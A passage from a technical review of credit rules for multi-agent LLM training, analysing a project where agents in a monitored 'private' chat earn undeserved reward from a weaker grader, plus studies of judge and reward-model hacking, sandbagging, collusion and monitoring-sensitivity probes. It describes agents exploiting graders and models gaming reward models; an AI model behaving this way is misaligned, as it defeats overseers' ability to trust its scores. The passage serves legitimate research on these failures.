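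Selecting only the messages with the largest credits causes a similar problem. Matteson ran identical batches of requests twice and found that 9 to 23% of the credit estimates for single tokens changed sign, counting changes to or from zero. When Matteson selected tokens whose credit was at least 0.5 in absolute value, 63 to 96% of the tokens selected in either run were selected in both.

There is little evidence yet on how much such noise harms training. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li and colleagues deliberately corrupted 0, 5 or 10% of the replayed steps while training a software agent, which then solved 36.2, 35.6 and 34.8% of 500 test problems, respectively. The drop from 36.2 to 34.8% is seven problems, and each figure comes from a single training run, so it could be chance. Averaging two alternative runs instead of using one recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, but they note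 that averaging can't generally remove an error that is always in the same direction.

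## Three credit rules under a grader weaker than the team

The experiments above nearly always scored the team against known answers. When there are no known answers, the team reward may come from a judge. Ben-Gal and Tong's baseline lemma implies that a gradient-correct credit rule then trains the agents toward whatever the judge scores highly, even when the judge is wrong. One experiment appears to show a credit rule avoiding this. Andrew Park trained a team under three credit rules in *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor* and found that one of the rules nearly eliminated undeserved reward from the judge. This was a 2026 project for a Stanford course on deep reinforcement learning and was not peer reviewed.

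### The team, the grader and the hidden tests

Three agents write a program together in a group chat. Each is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with its own small set of trainable weights. They take turns, up to a limit of eight, until one submits the final code. Their instructions describe the chat as private, but a grader reads all of it along with the code and returns a score from 0 to 1, which is the team reward. The grader is a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, and stays fixed during training.

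A separate program runs hidden tests on the code and records whether it passes. Neither the grader nor the training procedure uses the result, so Park could measure

over-reward gap = grader's score − true pass rate.

A failing program that scores 0.8 has a gap of 0.8, and a passing program with the same score has a gap of −0.2.

Park compared three ways of turning the grader's score into credit for each agent:

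- Shared reward gives every agent the grader's score.
- Replacement credit is the grader's score minus the score after the trainer resamples one agent's part and leaves the teammates' messages as they were. Park calls this rule COMA, but it uses one new sample instead of a learned critic.
- Per-agent grades come from asking the grader to score each agent's contribution separately.

Park trained each team five times, for 240 steps, on 200 short programming tasks and tested it on 50 tasks from a different collection, HumanEval+. The baseline was a single agent trained on the grader's score. The table gives averages over the five runs with their standard errors.

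| Training | True pass rate | Grader's score | Over-reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Three agents, shared reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Three agents, replacement credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Three agents, per-agent grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

The gap under replacement credit is 0.22 smaller than under either of the other rules. The difference is about 2.6 standard errors against shared reward and 4 against per-agent grades, so chance is unlikely to explain it, even with five runs. The evidence on pass rates is weaker, because replacement credit's lead of 0.10 over shared reward (five of the 50 tasks) is only 1.5 standard errors.

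The gap is the same under per-agent grades as under shared reward, so the results don't support Park's conclusion that per-agent grades widened it. Park had expected them to, because each agent would have its own grade to exploit. The single agent's gap is too uncertain to show whether working in a team changed the gap.

Park also writes that the effect grew with training. Between steps 120 and 240, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.03 under replacement credit and from 0.31 to 0.25 under per-agent grades, so the difference between the two rules only rose from 0.21 to 0.22. On the training tasks, the two gaps were similar at first and then separated, so the rules probably diverged mainly in the first half of training.

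### What the gap measures

The grader could hardly distinguish working code from broken code. Across the 1,000 test attempts, passing programs scored 0.73 on average and failing ones 0.61. About half the attempts failed, and roughly four in five of those still scored 0.5 or more. In its written reasons, the grader praised presentation and process, such as how the team discussed and revised its work, even when the code failed every test.

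This excess reward may not result from training. A grader that gave every program 0.7 would score all failing code too high from the start, and no agent could exploit it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly notes that adding a constant to the true reward makes the scores too high but leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. To find out how much of the gap came from training, we would need the untrained team's gap on the same 50 tasks, which Park does not report.

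A small gap also doesn't mean that the grader and the tests agreed. Suppose passing programs scored 0.73 under replacement credit, as they did overall. For the team's average to be 0.63, failing programs must then have scored 0.48. The grader would be overpaying 40% of the programs by 0.48 and underpaying the other 60% by 0.27, and these errors nearly cancel:

0.4 × 0.48 − 0.6 × 0.27 = 0.03.

The gap between the grader's score and the pass rate was 0.22 smaller under replacement credit than under shared reward, because the pass rate was 0.10 higher and the grader's score was 0.12 lower. So more than half of the improvement came from a lower grader score, which is the reward the team was trained to earn. The team's pass rate stayed at about 0.60 from step 120 to step 240 while the gap shrank, which implies that its grader score fell from about 0.70 to 0.63. A rule that trained the agents effectively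 on that score should have raised it.

### Why theory does not predict the result

Replacement credit rewards each agent for its effect on the grader's score, which includes the effect of presentation, whereas Park says it ties the reward to the agent's real effect. Suppose the grader adds 0.3 for a polished discussion, whether or not the code works. An agent that polishes its messages then gets 0.3 more under both shared reward and replacement credit, because the score that replacement credit subtracts comes from a different sample.

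Freezing the teammates' messages could make the problem worse. If one agent explains an approach and another submits the code, resampling the explanation leaves the code unchanged, so the first agent's credit depends only on how its messages affect the grader's score.

### How the credit enters the update

A better explanation may lie in the update. Park writes that each agent's credit multiplies the team's group-relative advantage. The more usual method would be to calculate each agent's advantage from its own credit. Taken literally, Park's formula is

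push on agent i = credit of i × (grader's score − group average) / spread of the group's scores.

Suppose the group's average score is 0.6 and its spread is 0.2. An agent's part raises the team's score to 0.8 in one run and lowers it to 0.4 in another. In both runs, a resampled part would give a team score of 0.6 on average, and the grader would give the agent a personal grade of 0.7.

| Agent's part | Team's advantage | Push, shared reward | Push, per-agent grade | Push, replacement credit |
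|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the score to 0.8 | +1 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Lowers the score to 0.4 | −1 | 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4 | 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7 | −0.2 × (−1) = 0.2 |

Shared reward and per-agent grades both encourage the first part and discourage the second. Replacement credit encourages both equally, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Encouraging every message equally has no net effect, by the baseline argument, so the agent learns nothing about which part the grader scored higher.

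In general, if an agent's part is worth d more than its average part, both factors contain d, and their product averages roughly d² divided by the spread, which is positive whether the part helped or hurt. The rarer outcome gets the larger push. If the agent's part is worth 0.8 four times in five and 0.4 otherwise, the average is 0.72, so d is 0.08 for the good part and −0.32 for the bad one, and the push toward the bad part is 16 times as strong. Training would lower the grader's score on tasks where high scores are common and raise it where they are rare.

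This reading fits several of the results. Shared reward and per-agent grades multiply the same advantage by a number that is never negative, so both rules push a given agent in the same direction, and their final scores were nearly identical. Replacement credit, the only rule that can reverse that direction, produced clearly different results. This reading would also explain why the grader's scores for the team trained with replacement credit fell during training.

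Replacement credit may therefore have protected the agents from a harmful reward by training them less effectively on it. Their pass rate of 0.60 is close to the 0.622 that the untrained model scored working alone in *More Than a Score* (2025). The comparison is rough because that paper used the full original HumanEval, whose tests are less strict. If the untrained team would also have passed about 60% of Park's tasks, replacement credit preserved the agents' ability and the other two rules reduced it.

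The agents did change under replacement credit, which counts against this explanation. Their true pass rate on the training tasks rose by 0.13, nearly as much as the 0.15 under shared reward. Part of the rise could come from tasks where good programs were rare at first, since the formula favors the rarer outcome. Park's code may also differ from the written formula.

If the code does calculate each agent's advantage from its own credit, noise is another possible cause. The credit is the difference between two scores from an unreliable grader, with only one resampled part for comparison. More noise would slow the agents' progress toward a high score, and therefore their exploitation of the grader's mistakes.

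Park could separate these explanations by comparing the rules at the same grader score instead of the same number of steps. If replacement credit still gave a higher pass rate, it would be steering the agents toward better code. Park could also train with shared reward at a lower learning rate. If that produced an equally small gap, the credit rule would not be needed.

### Changing the update without changing the judge

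The way a trainer uses a flawed score can also affect how much a model exploits it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school math problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that had the reference answers. In ordinary training, the gradient grew just as the model began to fool the judge, and the model's true accuracy collapsed. Penalizing large gradients prevented the collapse with the same judge. The penalty steers training away from narrow peaks, where a small change to the model changes the reward a lot.

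In this case the model also became more accurate, so the penalty did more than slow training down. The experiment shows that an improvement under a fixed judge need not come from a more accurate measure of contribution, though it doesn't show that Park's replacement credit works in the same way.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, changed the credit rule itself, for a single model whose reasoning steps each receive a score from a separate reward model. The usual rule, as in MAPPA, credits a step with its own score plus all later ones. Their alternative credits it with the lowest of those scores, and gives zero to steps after the lowest-scoring one. Suppose two planning steps score 0.9 each and the attempted solution scores −0.6:

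| Step | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First planning step | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Second planning step | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Solution | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Before a baseline is subtracted, the sum rule encourages planning and discourages solving. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained with it learned to plan without attempting a solution. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30 points on five math tests, down from 39.5 before training. The best version trained with the minimum rule and the same reward model averaged 49.3.

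The minimum rule only postponed the exploitation. Around step 270, true accuracy dropped sharply while the reward model's scores kept rising. Models trained only on those scores eventually produced irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", which the reward model scored highly. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems made training stable and raised the average to 53.3. Park's runs stopped at step 240, so they can't show whether the small gap under replacement credit would have lasted.

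### Whether the grader has to be weaker than the team

Park presents the experiment as a test of supervision by a weaker model, but uses only one pair of models, so the effect of the difference in strength is unknown. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) varied the judge while training single models on school math problems. The judges had no reference answers, and one of them was Llama 3.2 3B, Park's grader. The table shows results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, which answered 33% of the test problems correctly before training.

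| Judge | Accuracy after 150 steps | Answers accepted by the judge, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 60% → 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 60% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 47% → 58% |

All four judges were larger than the model they were judging, yet their acceptance rates rose while accuracy stayed flat or fell. A single model can therefore exploit a judge that is not weaker than itself. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, training increased acceptance of wrong answers less when the judge was initially better at ranking right answers above wrong ones (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge's own accuracy from that of its advantage over the policy, and the only judge smaller than its policy came from a different model family.

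The grader and the agents in Park's experiment are all Llama models. Zhang's survey of agent teams lists reward from a model in the same family as an open problem, because the grader and the agents may drift together until the reward becomes uninformative. Park's grader stayed fixed, so it could not drift with the agents, but it may share their biases about what good code and discussion look like. Using a grader from another family would test this.

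Wang's work may also explain why Park's gains on the training tasks did not carry over to held-out tasks, where accuracy stayed flat or fell between steps 120 and 240 under every rule. In two of Wang's combinations, accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 13 and 23 points in the first 50 steps, but it barely changed when the model always chose its most probable next token. The model had mostly become more consistent in giving its usual answer. Park's agents could have done the same, or they could have learned features specific to the 200 training tasks.

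Wang included another control, training on correct answers with the same settings. This raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5.4 points but gave no detectable gain for the 0.5-billion one, so the smaller policy's lack of improvement under a judge was not specific to the judge. The equivalent control for Park's team, training on the hidden tests, would show how much it could have improved with an accurate reward.

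### The probes for free-riding and holding back

To look for free-riding, Park replaced one trained agent with the untrained model and measured the change in the grader's score. In the three-agent teams, the score changed by at most 0.03. Park concludes that there was little free-riding, but replacing a free-rider would also change the score very little. The teammates may also have made up for the untrained agent, or training may have hardly changed the agent it replaced. Counting how many hidden tests the team passes with one agent removed would be more informative, because the grader's score depends so little on correctness.

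For the single agent, the same test replaces the whole team with the untrained model. The change was 0.16, but Park's text and table give it opposite signs, so it doesn't show whether training raised or lowered the grader's score.

Another probe compared each agent's contribution alone with its contribution in the team, to detect agents that hold back. The difference was 0.43 under shared reward, 0.37 under replacement credit and 0.26 under per-agent grades. Park found no clear sign of holding back. The single agent scored 0.33 on the same measure although it had no team, so differences of this size probably reflect something else.

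Park also trained a simple classifier to predict from a chat's words whether its over-reward gap was in the higher or lower half. It was right 67 to 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Park calls this a collusion probe, but accuracy was highest for the single agent, which had no other agent to collude with. The result suggests that wording is related to over-reward. It may also reflect task difficulty, since failing programs have the largest gaps and a chat's words reveal its task.

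Another comparison tested whether agents behaved differently when told that the chat was monitored. A difference that looked clear at step 120 did not hold up at step 240 with more runs, and Park reports it as inconclusive. The main result could also fail to hold up with other models or a larger set of test tasks.

None of the probes tested credit claiming. Per-agent grades seem most vulnerable to it, because a false claim could raise an agent's grade without changing the code. Detecting this would require tracing each part of the final program to the agent that first proposed it, then checking whether the grades matched the proposals or the claims.
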